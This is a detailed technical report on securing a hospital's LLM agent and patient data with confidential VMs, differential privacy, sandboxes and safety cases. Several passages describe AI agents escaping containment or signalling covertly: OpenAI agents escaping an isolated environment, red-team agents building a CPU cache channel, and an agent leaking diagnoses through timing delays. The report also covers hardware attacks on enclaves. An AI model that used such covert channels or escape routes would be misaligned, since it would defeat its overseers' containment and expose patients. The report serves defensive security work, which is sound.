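At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen pairs, the attack flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. With equal numbers of training and unseen pairs, a flag was right about 59% of the time. If only a tenth of the tested pairs had come from the training data, it would have been right about 14% of the time. Paraphrasing the pairs first gave a similar result, 1.59%, so an attacker may not need the exact wording. Nemecek and colleagues call the work preliminary. They tested pairs individually, and an attacker who could combine many pairs about one patient might do better.

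Other fine-tuned models leak much more. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares existing attacks at the same 1% rate of false alarms. No attack flagged more than 5% of the training examples from one healthcare data set, but the best flagged about 41% from another medical set and from a set of news articles. Low leakage in a test of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and even for the same model it covers only the attacks tested.

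### Treating the weights as patient data

It is hard to call a model's weights anonymous if a person with ordinary skills can extract patients' names from them. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MammothDP* that the European Health Data Space requires secure processing and also allows studies to be released only in an anonymised format. Weights like those from the Yale experiment would be unlikely to qualify. It is less clear whether a model that has resisted every known attack would.

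*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's paper on a model trained with privacy protections, states that a model can, in certain cases, generate its training data. It avoids implying that the model contains a copy of that data. The distinction may matter in a copyright dispute, but it makes little difference to a patient whose name appears in an answer.

The hospital should therefore protect the weights as it protects the records, with the same encryption, the same short list of people with access and the same care over backups, unless it has good evidence that the weights reveal nothing about individuals. If a patient's record must be deleted, erasing it from the database doesn't remove what the model learned from it. More training doesn't reliably remove it either, because Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of what a model had memorised in an earlier stage of medical training survived later fine-tuning.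 The hospital may have to go back to the base model and fine-tune it again without that patient's data.

### A limit that covers every attack

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one item of data can change what a procedure releases. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one includes an extra item. Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness, such as a training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

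P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose the extra item is Anna's record, and S contains all the weights for which an attacker's test flags Anna as present in the data. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a test that wrongly flags Anna 1% of the time when she is absent can flag her at most about 2.7% of the time, plus δ, when she is present. This limit holds for every possible test, even if the attacker knows all the other records.

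The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, it is about 7.4% when ε is 2 and about 55% when ε is 4. When ε is 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so it rules out almost nothing at that rate. Real attacks may still succeed far less often than the limit allows, but the hospital would again be relying on experiments for evidence of that.

The other number, δ, allows for rare failures and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. A procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's file out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1 in 10,000, even though it would expose a patient every time.

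Further processing of a private result can't weaken the guarantee, provided it doesn't use the original data again. The hospital could copy the weights, publish them or let someone else fine-tune them, and Anna would keep the same protection. But the guarantee covers only the training data, so it doesn't limit what the agent reveals if it later opens Anna's file to write a letter.

### Clipping, noise and the unit of protection

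During training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model's performance on it. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a recognisable mark. Private training limits the length of each gradient g to a chosen value C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is and one of length 20 shrinks to 1. The program adds up the clipped gradients in a batch, adds random noise to the total for every weight, and updates the model. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. Each update weakens the privacy guarantee, so the program also tracks ε and δ throughout training.

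VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, shows why private training needs so much data. It was trained with a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. Each example can contribute at most C to an update, while the noise across a billion weights has a total length of roughly 0.61 × √10⁹ × C, or about 19,000C. The noise therefore hides any single example, but a common pattern can still come through because a batch whose examples all pushed in the same direction could contribute up to 518,000C. A hospital with 10,000 records could contribute at most 10,000C, which is less than the noise. Adjusting far fewer weights reduces the total noise, which is a good reason to do so when fine-tuning privately.

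VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. The values of ε add up across items about the same person, so seven copies give an ε of up to 14, which barely limits what an attacker could learn.

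Hospital patients usually have several records. If the hospital protects each record with an ε of 1, a patient with five records has an ε of 5, and the limit on an attacker's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 2.7% to about 99%. To protect the patient, the hospital has to treat all their records as one item and clip the combined gradient. Patients with long illnesses, whose records may be the most useful, would then influence the model no more than patients with one visit.

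The way the hospital runs the training can also undo the guarantee. Kirschte and colleagues point out that a host can restore a TEE to an earlier state and make it repeat a private calculation with fresh noise. An attacker who averaged 100 such results would cut the noise to a tenth. They propose limiting how often the calculation runs, because limiting only what it releases would still let the host time each repetition. They also note that trying many training settings and privately choosing the best can double or triple ε.

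### What private training costs

VaultGemma's developers say it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11.2 on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8 for a recent non-private model of the same size and 6.0 for the larger but much older GPT-2. However, the developers detected no memorisation when they prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples. The same test detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

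Private fine-tuning starts from an ordinary model, so the model loses less general knowledge but may become worse at learning new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles about AI topics that were in the fine-tuning data but too recent for its original training.

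| Training | Average share of claims that the source article supported |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At an ε of 8, the model was no more accurate than before fine-tuning. The drop in accuracy at an ε of 16 could be due to chance when every topic is weighted equally. Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models wrote something false in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. In a discharge letter, this could mean an invented drug dose. The private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

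This may be less of a loss for the hospital than it seems. Fine-tuning should teach the model how the hospital writes letters, which thousands of records share. The model doesn't need to learn Anna's drug dose, because the agent can read it in her file. Private training suits this arrangement well, provided the hospital tests whether the letters agree with the files. The hospital still has to decide who may see an answer based on Anna's file.

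### Checking results before they leave

Britain's trusted research environments place few restrictions on approved researchers working inside them and apply the main limits when something is about to leave, according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*. DARE UK, the national programme for such environments, reports in *SACRO* that two expert staff typically check each output, which is expensive and causes delays.

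Checkers know what to look for in a table. A cell that counts one patient over 90 with a rare disease may identify that patient. Two tables that look harmless separately can also reveal someone when combined. If one counts 12 clinic patients with HIV and another counts 11 of them under 80, exactly one is 80 or older.

Checkers can't inspect a trained model this way. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that trusted research environments had no mature process for checking models, and warned that a model may be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing revealing in it. In 2022, the UK project GRAIMATTER published recommendations for releasing models. Its successor, SACRO, extended and simplified the tools and added guidance for staff. The SDC-REBOOT network now coordinates the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence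 and Machine Learning*, a guidance page for output checkers.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's software for checking models. Before training, the software warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and the usual default allows a final group of one person. After training, the software attacks the model and writes a report for the checkers.

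One of its attacks takes a patient's record with a value missing, such as HIV status, and guesses the value that makes the model most confident. Some correct guesses are harmless because they reflect general patterns that a useful model should learn. The software therefore compares the attack's success rate on patients in the training data with its rate on other patients. If the rates are 12% and 8%, the ratio is 1.5, and anything above 1 suggests a leak.

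Smith and colleagues also warn against judging a model by average risk. The attack on Llemr performed close to guessing on average, but an average can hide a few patients whom an attacker could identify with confidence. The software therefore includes a worst-case test, in which the attacker learns from the same records the researcher used. This gives staff some margin against attacks that appear after the release.

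The software supports common statistical models and neural networks built with the Keras library, but Smith and colleagues don't discuss large language models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) also deals with simpler models. DARE UK has since included SACRO in a wider set of tools, and *TREvolution Components* describes it as supporting AI models from the start of a project to its output. Even so, a checker who receives a fine-tuned language model will probably need specialist help with extraction and membership tests. If the model was trained on patient data without differential privacy, it is usually safer to keep the weights inside the enclave and let outside researchers send questions.

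### A sandbox inside a confidential VM

The hospital may also have to run software that it can't inspect. The serving program's supplier might have added code that copies prompts, and frequent updates make a full review impractical. Continuum, a system from Edgeless Systems, combines two forms of protection so that users don't have to trust that code. NVIDIA, which worked with Edgeless on the system, describes the design.

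A confidential VM keeps the cloud operator out. Inside it, the supplier's code runs in a version of the gVisor sandbox that blocks the code's network traffic. The code's only connection to the outside is an encryption proxy. A user verifies the system through an attestation service and agrees on a key, then sends an encrypted prompt. The proxy decrypts the prompt, passes it to the code, and encrypts the answer for the user. The user still has to trust the processor, the GPU, the VM's small operating system, the sandbox and the proxy. These change less often than the supplier's code, and the user can verify them.

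This prevents the code from posting prompts to an outside server, but doesn't by itself stop it from keeping one user's prompt in memory and returning it to another. An accomplice with an ordinary account could send an agreed phrase and receive a doctor's earlier question in a properly encrypted reply. The operator can prevent this by giving each user a separate sandbox or clearing the sandbox between users, though reloading a large model each time would be slow.

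### Attesting the connections

Attestation normally identifies the software in each VM but not where that software may send data. *Sharing is caring* presents MICA, an addition to the firmware of Arm's confidential VMs that extends attestation to their connections. Some of its developers also worked on Airlock, which separates an agent from its supervisor. MICA applies the same separation to a whole chain of VMs from suppliers who don't trust one another.

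The hospital could use four VMs: one for the model, one for a filter that reads prompts and answers, one for the agent and one for the network gateway. The setup would work as follows:

1. Each VM starts normally, then gives the firmware a policy listing the memory it may share and the VMs it may share it with.
2. The policy can also restrict those other VMs. The agent's policy might require that the filter connect only to the agent and the model.
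3. The firmware follows every connection and checks that the policies agree. If they conflict, it shuts down the VM that is trying to join.
4. Once accepted, a policy can't change, and the firmware blocks memory sharing that it doesn't list.
5. The hospital receives one signed report covering all four VMs and their connections, and only then releases the records key.

The third step is similar to an engineer tracing what an enclave can reach through its permitted services, but here the firmware does the tracing and enforces the result. Even if the model's supplier completely changed its software, the model's VM would still have no route to the host. Only the gateway can send data out, so it must be correct. If the hospital relies on the filter to judge content, the filter must work too.

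MICA's speed, like Airlock's, was measured on a development board. The extra checks added 2 to 4% to a VM's start time, plus about 1.5 seconds to load a policy. Generating a report on three VMs took 598 milliseconds. Running VMs exchanged messages 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than they could by encrypting them and passing them through the host's memory. MICA can block or disguise some signals that a VM might send to the host, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing or the processor's internal state. It also doesn't track the data that passes through the connections it controls.

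### The same record in other words

Suppose a patient's record reads "Maria Keller, 47, baker, admitted 3 March after an overdose." Someone with no right to see it asks the hospital's agent for local news, and the agent replies, "The woman who runs the bakery was in hospital in early spring. She had taken too many pills." The reply contains no name, exact date or long copied passage, but any neighbour would know who the woman is.

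| Control | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|
| Search for 30 copied tokens | It finds nothing |
| Search for names and dates | It finds nothing definite |
| Graded answers | The model may hold back the detail, but nothing guarantees it |
| Differentially private fine-tuning | It limits what the model can have learned from Maria's record in training, but not what the agent reads in her file |
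| Human checker | A careful reader may notice, but can't read every answer |
| Recomputing the output | The tokens match, so the reply passes |
| Continuum | The proxy encrypts the reply and delivers it to the person who asked |
| MICA | The reply has to pass through the filter and the gateway, but the firmware doesn't judge its meaning |

Li and colleagues tested models trained on medical literature and similar text. They found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they counted near-copies and text with the same meaning as they did with exact matching. A filter could use similar measures, but it would need access to the records for comparison. It would also have to distinguish Maria's story from an ordinary letter about another overdose, and a strict setting would block many legitimate letters.

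Controlling what information the model has when it writes is more reliable. The hospital could combine one-patient tokens with a new agent session for each patient, and clear the agent's memory after each session. If the weights contain nothing about individual patients, the agent then has no source for Maria's story when somebody asks about another patient or the local news. Continuum's sandbox or MICA's policies could help keep the sessions apart.

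## Side channels, covert channels and physical attacks

Separate sessions and signed network policies control the data that a VM sends, but a running VM also reveals information through the size and timing of its replies, its pattern of memory accesses, and the way its work can slow other programs on the same processor. An observer can use these effects to learn about an enclave's contents without breaching its software boundary. Such leaks weaken an enclave's ability to hide its contents from the host and to keep sensitive data from leaving.

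### Accidental and deliberate signals

A side channel leaks information by accident, through effects such as timing, size or power use. In a covert channel, a sender inside the enclave deliberately uses the same effects to pass information to a receiver who knows how to interpret them.

Suppose the hospital's agent takes longer to summarise a thick file than a thin one. This delay is a side channel, because someone who times the replies can guess which patients have long histories. If hidden instructions make the agent wait two extra seconds whenever a patient has HIV, the delay becomes a covert channel, even if the text of the reply is harmless.

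A cooperating sender makes the attacker's job much easier. If the receiver misreads 10% of signals, the sender can send each one five times, and the majority reading will be wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker's program running in the agent's shell would also omit precautions that a careful programmer can take, such as writing code whose timing doesn't depend on the patient's data.

Side channels are therefore the main concern when the hospital runs a fixed program it trusts. Covert channels matter more for an agent that may follow hidden instructions and run its own code, and the defences against them have to be outside the agent's control. As with messages hidden in the choice of tokens, even a very slow channel can leak a small secret. At one bit per second, an agent could reveal which of 1,000 possible diagnoses a patient has in about ten seconds.

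### What encrypted traffic gives away

Web connections normally use TLS, an encryption standard that hides the text of a message but adds only a small constant to its size, so an eavesdropper can estimate the original length. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending tokens as the model generates them, which gives the eavesdropper a sequence of lengths and delays. That sequence might reveal a test result even though "positive" and "negative" both have eight letters, because the advice that follows would probably differ.

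In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation with a language model. They considered an eavesdropper who can watch the traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They took 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

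For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97% on a measure where 100% means it ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The paper's text puts these models above 98%, but only 13 reach that level in its table. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. In a separate test on GPT-4o, raising the temperature made no statistically significant difference, so sampling words more randomly is a poor way to hide the topic.

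For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each of these. They rightly advise caution, because their figures are consistent with a test set of only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among those would have cut the projected share of correct flags from 100% to under 5%.

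The attack's flags would be correct more often at a hospital, where sensitive topics are more common. The attack raised no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13 in 10,000. Even at that rate, if one hospital conversation in 50 is about HIV and the attack finds a fifth of them, about three in four of the conversations it flags would be about HIV.

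### Padding, batching and fake packets

A service can hide the length of each token by adding random filler, send several tokens together, or insert fake packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which was particularly resistant to these defences.

| Defence | Attack's score before | Attack's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
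| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Other models benefited more. On Grok 3 Mini, for example, fake packets cut the score for an attack based only on packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1%. Batching protected some of the services that already used it more than others. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time and was much harder to attack.

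McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. The attack results predate these fixes. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding Microsoft adopted probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

The hospital can protect discharge letters better because they don't need streaming. Its server could finish each letter, pad it to 8 kilobytes and send it in one piece. Padding would add little traffic, but at 50 tokens per second the doctor would wait about 20 seconds before seeing any of a 700-word letter. The eavesdropper could still see how long the letter took to write, unless the server released letters on a fixed schedule.

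Fixed message sizes and schedules work better against a covert channel than random padding, which only adds noise that a cooperating sender can overcome by repeating the message. If a gateway outside the agent makes every reply the same size and sends it at a set time, the agent can no longer signal through size or small delays, though it can still hide a message in the text of its replies.

### How a tokeniser reveals the prompt

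Leaks also occur inside the machine. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokeniser converts the text into token numbers using lookup tables. In confidential deployments, the tokeniser usually runs on the main processor, inside the confidential VM. Software on the host can't read the VM's encrypted memory, but it can detect which parts the VM uses.

Suppose a prompt contains the word "flu". A common type of tokeniser starts with the separate letters, then checks a table for pairs it can join. It looks up f+l and l+u, joins whichever pair has priority, and checks again. If it joins f and l, the next lookup is fl+u. Each entry has a fixed address while the server is running, so an observer who knows the layout can follow these lookups and work out the word. The tables are public, and a host can learn where they are in memory by sending its own prompts.

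*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts on Intel TDX with over 90% similarity to the original text. Memory encryption does little to hide a prompt, such as a referral letter, from a cloud operator able to carry out this attack. The tokeniser is a particularly good target because it works directly on the original text. Most of the model's later work is matrix multiplication, which depends much less on the individual words.

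### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious memory hides which entry a program is looking up by making any two sequences of lookups of the same length look alike. One common design arranges the table as a tree and reads a whole path through it for each lookup. Lee and colleagues found that this design made the tokeniser about 19 times slower. Tokenisation normally accounts for only 3 to 10% of the wait for the first token, but the design made that wait 3.1 times longer on average. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU, where the host can't observe its memory accesses, made it more than 600 times slower because GPUs handle this kind of branching work badly.

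OTRO instead keeps the table in a secretly shuffled order, with a small temporary store for entries it has already used. For each lookup, it searches the whole temporary store and reads one slot from the shuffled table. If the entry is already in the store, OTRO reads an unused dummy slot, so repeated words don't produce repeated accesses to the same slot. After a set number of lookups, it has to reshuffle the table. In a version that made users wait for the reshuffle, the tokeniser was 114 times slower.

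The tables never change while the model is running, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while it uses the others. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenises the next. Lee and colleagues tested this on four models in a TDX confidential VM with an H100 GPU.

With prompts of 2,000 words, three of the models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as their unprotected versions, although the wait was only about 260 milliseconds. With prompts of 100,000 words, they were 2 to 4% faster than the unprotected versions. The fourth model, Gemma-4B, still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on prompts of more than 16,000 words, because its GPU work finished too quickly to cover the time spent reshuffling. The copies needed 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory, which is modest for a server that runs these models.

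In a separate test under load, OTRO's throughput was within about 2% of an ordinary server's. However, OTRO sped up processing by dividing prompts into chunks, which the ordinary server didn't do but could have. The comparison therefore understates how much OTRO's protections reduce throughput.

OTRO still reveals the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested how well an attacker with a complete list of 20,000 real prompts could use this to identify the one a user had sent. Length alone narrowed the choice to about 46 prompts on average. The exact number of lookups would have narrowed it to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide that number. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, length alone left about two candidates. An attacker is unlikely to have a list of every possible referral letter, but might have the hospital's standard forms. The hospital can pad its inputs to a few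 fixed sizes, which adds some processing.

OTRO protects only the tokeniser. If an attacker's program runs inside the confidential VM, it can still send data to a cooperating host by accessing memory in a pattern the host can read.

### Processors shared between virtual machines

Two VMs on one physical machine can affect each other's speed, even if no network connects them. According to TechCentral.ie, agents in OpenAI's containment tests sent signals between separate VMs.

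A covert channel matters most when the receiver has access that the sender lacks, and much less when both VMs hold the same records and have the same network permissions. The hospital's fine-tuning VM holds thousands of records but has no network connection, while its agent's VM can contact other clinics. A covert channel from the first to the second could let data out despite the network rules, so the hospital should run the two VMs on different physical machines.

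A dedicated host keeps other customers' VMs off the machine but leaves some capacity idle. VMs on different hosts may still influence each other through a shared log server or storage system, since heavy use by one can delay the other. Removing a shared service closes that route, but the hospital then has to run separate copies or do without. Restricting precise clocks, as NVIDIA's confidential mode does, makes small delays harder for both attackers and engineers to measure. A sender can get around this by signalling more slowly, but short sessions limit how much it can send. At one bit per second, a ten-minute session could leak at most 75 bytes, which is too little for a full record but enough for a name and a diagnosis.

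OpenAI has added systems to detect covert channels, according to TechCentral.ie. These systems must distinguish signals from normal changes in workload, which is probably hardest when the signal is slow. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to communicate across the boundaries between agents.

### Attacks on the memory hardware

Someone who can open the server can also install an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or alter the traffic between memory and processor. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used one to record which memory addresses a protected program accessed. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) explains that this attack could identify the English words someone had looked up in a protected dictionary program. The tokeniser attack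 works on the same principle but uses host software instead of hardware.

In 2025, researchers published three cheaper attacks that went further. Battering RAM and WireTap work on computers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on those with the newer DDR5. The protections they affect include SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM.

| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Affected systems | Access and equipment |
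|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard; a device costing about $50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Confidential computing on servers with DDR4 | A device at the memory connection; at most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | A device at the memory slot and control of the operating system's kernel; under $1,000 |

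The devices for the two DDR4 attacks cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven says Battering RAM needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. An Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though it requires control of the kernel as well as the device. A cloud operator would normally have both physical and kernel access.

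*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same value to the same address twice with the same key, it produces the same encrypted value. If a program stores a patient's HIV status at a fixed address, an observer can see whether the encrypted value has changed, and an observer who knows the status on one occasion can recognise the same status later. The consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Other processors would need a new encryption engine to do the same, so a software update can't fully solve the problem.

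TEE.fail can also extract the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers obtained some of these keys from fully updated machines, then used stolen keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode and run AI workloads without TEE protection. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge a report for an ordinary VM, pass the check the hospital makes before releasing its records, and receive the records key in that VM.

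### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. The companies had released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier memory attack by the team behind Battering RAM, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

Keysight notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. This is a defensible choice for a manufacturer, since stopping someone who can handle the components is expensive, but it fits poorly with how the industry describes these products. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition lists people with physical access to the hardware among the unauthorised parties, and SecurityWeek describes SGX and SEV-SNP as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders. A hospital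 relying on either description could easily believe it had protection that the manufacturers don't promise.

### Who can open the hospital's server

A confidential VM still protects the hospital against an intruder in another country who steals a cloud administrator's password, because installing an interposer requires physical access to the server. But the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated SEV-SNP's integrity protection using software alone. Manufacturers can fix many flaws of this kind with updates.

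*TEE Anchor* argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks. This is true of attacks by outsiders, but the cloud operator employs the guards, and the hospital chose a confidential VM so that it wouldn't have to trust the operator. A technician who replaces memory modules may have physical access without control of the kernel, but the operator can arrange both physical access and kernel control. The hospital's protection from the operator therefore depends on who can open the server and who would notice.

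If the hospital accepts any valid AMD signature, an attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key in private and use it to forge a report. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from a list of processors in the operator's data centre. It would have to update the list whenever the operator replaced a machine, and the list wouldn't help if the operator extracted a key from one of those processors.

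Contracts can require the operator to keep servers in locked cages, send two people to every repair and record who opens each machine. These measures are worthwhile, but the hospital can't check them from a signed report. The hospital could also place its own server in a building run by another company, so that the people with keys to the room don't have administrative rights on the machine. For records such as psychiatric notes, it may prefer to keep the server in its own locked room, though it would then have to buy the GPUs and watch its own staff.

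## How the strength of an enclave is stated and checked

The hospital can compare a signed report with an expected value, but it cannot check a supplier's claim that an agent "is sandboxed". The term covers both an ordinary Linux process with a few system calls blocked and a microVM with no network device, so no experiment could prove the claim false for either. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder, which sells sandboxing software, argues that poorly built sandboxes are common and that buyers need a testable definition to tell them from good ones.

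A testable claim names an adversary, an asset, a boundary, assumptions and a time period. The hospital could claim that, for the next 90 days, someone who controls every document the agent reads and gains guest root can't get more than ten patients' records an hour out of the VM in any one session. It would also have to state its assumptions, for example that the hypervisor, the network gateway and the record database work as documented.

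To test this claim, the hospital could fill a copy of the system with invented patients, give a tester guest root, and count the records that reach an outside machine. An eleventh record within the hour would disprove the claim. Because the claim names its adversaries and assets, readers can see that it omits the cloud operator and the model's weights, so the hospital needs separate claims for those. The claim has a 90-day limit because software changes and attackers improve.

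### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades an AI developer's defences by the strongest attacker they should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level two professionals looking for easy targets, and level three criminal groups and insiders. Level four should stop routine operations by the world's most capable state hacking organisations, and level five should stop their top-priority operations.

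RAND recommended confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running. Against the strongest attackers, it also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and new hardware that answers prompts without releasing the weights. It expected this to take several years of investment. Even with perfect attestation, a rented confidential VM would fall well short of level five, because the hospital shares a building, a network and a supply chain with people it can't vet.

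The levels clearly define the adversary and the asset, but TechRadar points out that they concern the theft of weights from a lab and don't measure whether a sandbox contains an agent. A developer could meet level five and still run an agent that emails a patient's file to the wrong clinic, because that failure doesn't involve the theft of weights.

### The agent sandbox taxonomy

A community project published in March 2026 scores the sandbox itself. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, covers seven layers of defence and seven kinds of threat. Each layer gets a strength score:

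- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit works only if the program inside cooperates.
- 2: software enforces it and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it is in place.
- 4: the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all.

The *agent sandbox taxonomy* by georgebuilds gives a separate score for how finely the operator can set each limit. A score of 0 means no control, 1 means an on–off switch, 2 means a list of what to allow or block, and 3 means separate rules for each resource.

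If the hospital adopts the main protections from the earlier examples, the definitions give roughly these strength scores:

| Layer | Control in the hospital's system | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | The agent's shell runs in a microVM | 4 |
| Resource limits | The hypervisor caps processor time and memory | 2 |
| Files | The guest has no shared folders, and the database limits each session to ten patients' files an hour | 4 for the host's files, 2 for the records |
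| Network | A gateway outside the guest blocks unlisted destinations | 2 |
| Credentials | A supervisor outside the guest adds them to approved requests | 4 |
| Actions | Each token permits one message about one patient | 2 |
| Observability | A separate system stores the log | 2 |

The file layer gets one score for protecting the host's files, which don't exist inside the guest, and another for protecting patients' records, some of which must be there. Anyone comparing products by score therefore needs to know which asset each score covers.

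Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The hospital meets this standard, but its agent could still put a patient's psychiatric history into a permitted letter about a broken wrist. A confidential VM would score no higher than an ordinary one, because the compute score measures how well the host is protected from the agent, not how well the agent is protected from the host.

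TechRadar tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, using only public disclosures. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism, so TechRadar left compute isolation unscored, along with files and resource limits. The network appeared to score 2, which meets the data-theft rule's threshold, but the agents got through it. That threshold may be enough for a careless program but too low for a model that can find new flaws in the software enforcing the limit.

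The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, and supplies a program that tests a sandbox from the inside. It advises combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This works only if the stronger control can't be bypassed. If one tool sends traffic through a strict gateway and another leaves a direct connection open, the direct connection determines how strong that layer is. TechRadar also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

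### A safety case for the hospital

A safety case can cover those omissions. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI uses safety cases to decide whether its frontier training and evaluations can go ahead. For the hospital's enclave, the argument could have four premises:

1. The boundary is configured as described.
2. No known path crosses it.
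3. Staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it.
4. The damage before they stopped it would be tolerable.

The second premise covers only known paths, so the third and fourth have to deal with the unknown ones. They provide less protection if one flaw can defeat several premises. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance per year of crossing the boundary by an unknown path, and the monitoring misses one crossing in ten. The chance of an unnoticed crossing is then 0.5% a year. If half of the unknown paths also let the agent switch off the monitoring, that chance rises to 2.75%.

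Attestation supports the first premise for software inside the VM, provided the measurement covers everything that affects the software's behaviour. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely failure. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design by the security company Trail of Bits, which found vulnerabilities caused by such gaps. The measurement can miss feature flags and environment variables, which change what a program does without changing its code. If an unmeasured setting made the hospital's serving program send its logs to the supplier, the host could turn it on and the signed report would still match. An intruder who took over the guest's kernel after start-up could also replace files that the hardware had already measured.

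The gateway's rules and the database's limit are outside the VM, so the VM's attestation doesn't cover them. The hospital can check them by running a test program in the VM that tries to reach a forbidden address, look up an unlisted name and open an eleventh patient's file. The hospital should repeat the test after every change, because OpenAI's September escape came from a configuration error, which can appear at any time after a system passes inspection.

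### Searching for a way out

The usual evidence for the second premise is adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system before an attacker does. While rebuilding its research environment, OpenAI used teams of agents to do this on a scale no hospital could match. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the tests used "hundreds of billions of tokens" and some of the company's most capable models, including one specialised in cybersecurity.

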